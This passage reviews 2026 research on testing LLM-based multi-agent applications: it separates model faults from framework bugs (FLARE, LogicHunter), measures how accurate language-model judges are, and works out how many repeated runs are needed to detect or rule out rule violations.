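### Faults in the model and faults in the code around it

When an agent breaks a rule, the cause may be the language model or the software that runs the model and passes on its calls. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, tested 16 small open-source applications in which several agents work together, all built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework, and found both kinds of fault. In one application, which makes short videos, a "director" agent is supposed to end the session when the video is ready. But a setting forbids any agent to speak twice in a row, so the director can never end the session after making the video, and the agents keep talking.

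FLARE uses a language model to extract each agent's tasks and the permitted speaking orders from the application's code and prompts. It then runs a greybox loop that measures coverage of these tasks and orders instead of code coverage. To mutate a test, it changes the order of the agents, an agent's model, or the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. It keeps the user's task the same because a different task would need a different oracle.

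FLARE reported 61 failures, of which five were crashes. In 15 of the others, an agent did not follow its instructions; for example, one analysed property listings in Milan instead of Rome. These are most plausibly faults of the model. Another 11 came from badly set stopping conditions or limits on the number of rounds, and seven from code that could not recover when a tool failed.

The total is uncertain, though. Two language-model agents decide what counts as a failure, and Hui and colleagues report a human check of the extracted specifications (61 of 64 parts were correct) but not of the failures. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67. Some failures may also occur only with the altered model or temperature, not in the released application.

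*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026), by contrast, finds faults only in the surrounding code. It fuzzes LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three libraries for building agents. A language model writes code that uses a library's functions in unusual but permitted ways and adds assertions about the results. This exposed 40 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. In 32 cases, the library gave a wrong result without raising an error. For example, LlamaIndex stored facts as Python lists but looked for duplicates using tuples, a different data type, so it never recognised a duplicate. An agent that relied on this store could give a repeated fact too much weight.

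Developers can separate the two kinds of fault by replacing the model's replies with prepared ones. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique, called mocking. It makes a test repeatable, and a failure then points to the surrounding code or to the test itself. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) replays whole recorded traces and checks their tool calls, answers and order against rules. The checks gave the right verdict on all 55 synthetic cases, but none of these cases used a live model. Gupta notes that passing the stored cases does not show that a changed agent behaves correctly.

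### Language models as judges

Judging is especially hard when real faults are rare. Long and colleagues collected 1,000 failed tests, of which only 28 had exposed a real bug in a library. They gave GPT-5.2 each test and its error message. It flagged about 17 of the bugs but also about 41 of the other 972 tests, so only 29 percent of its reports were right. Most reports were wrong despite a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent because harmless failures outnumbered bugs by about 35 to 1.

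LogicHunter's own judge uses a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, but lets it read the source code, search the documentation and run experiments. It reports a bug only if four separate sessions agree. About 91 percent of its reports were right, and it found 72 percent of the bugs. Without the agreement rule, it found 24 bugs instead of 20, but false alarms rose from 2 to 12. If the sessions' errors were independent, four sessions would almost never agree on a false alarm. The two false alarms that remained suggest that the sessions have some errors in common, which running the same model again will not remove.

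A formula can also encode a different meaning of a rule than the one a judge applies. Elkoussy and Perez asked agents questions about computer code and used a formula that required every name or number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separately decided whether the trace supported the answer. The two verdicts matched on 77.6 percent of traces, but about 75 percent would have matched by chance because both methods rejected most answers. The formula accepted 20.9 percent of answers and the judge only 6.4 percent. One weakness of the formula is that it accepts refusals, because they contain no names or numbers to check.

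A judge may also give different scores to the same trace. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) compared this variation with the difference between two runs of the same agent. A second run changed the score more than a second judgement did on eight of ten measures, and slightly less on the other two.

### How many runs establish a violation

An agent may break a rule in one conversation and follow it in the next, even if the tester changes nothing. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, five identical runs gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test scenarios. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks and found that overall scores varied between runs even with the temperature set to zero, with standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points. One reason, according to *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain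 Diagnoses* (2026), is that a server processes requests in batches, which can change the output.

A single trace is enough to show that an agent can break a precedence rule, but the tester should first make sure that the agent was at fault. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists environmental conditions as another possible cause of a failed run. The method in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore excludes runs with signs of a technical fault, such as a dead test environment or no tool calls at all.

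Showing that violations are rare takes many more runs. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one violation in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Violation rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

AgenTest held three conversations about each specification, using a different test in each. Even if all three had used the same test, finding no violation would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 63 percent. The agent therefore may not reliably follow the 415 specifications for which AgenTest found no violation with DeepSeek.

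The formula can also be too optimistic. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) points out that the formula fails when runs affect one another, for example through a shared machine. The value of p also depends on the simulated user's strategy, so it may be very different for real customers.

Comparing two versions of an agent is expensive too. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a ten-percentage-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. This estimate fits an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, while one that succeeds half the time would need about 210 runs. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj reduces the number of runs with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and returns "inconclusive" if it never is. In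 his experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78 percent.

For rules that must hold every time, an average success rate can be misleading. An agent that complies 95 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of never breaking the rule over 100 independent runs. *BC-Bench* (2026) therefore reports pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. BARC-Bench applies the same standard with five attempts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing begins and suggests more runs where mistakes have greater consequences. For example, a bank might test transfers hundreds of times and requests for opening hours only a few times.

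More runs also make a false alarm from an imperfect oracle more likely. AgenTest's oracle wrongly reported a violation in about 2.5 percent of compliant runs. At that rate, 59 runs of an agent that never broke the rule would have a 78 percent chance of producing at least one false report. The tester therefore has to review the reported traces by hand or, where the rule allows it, check them with a formula.
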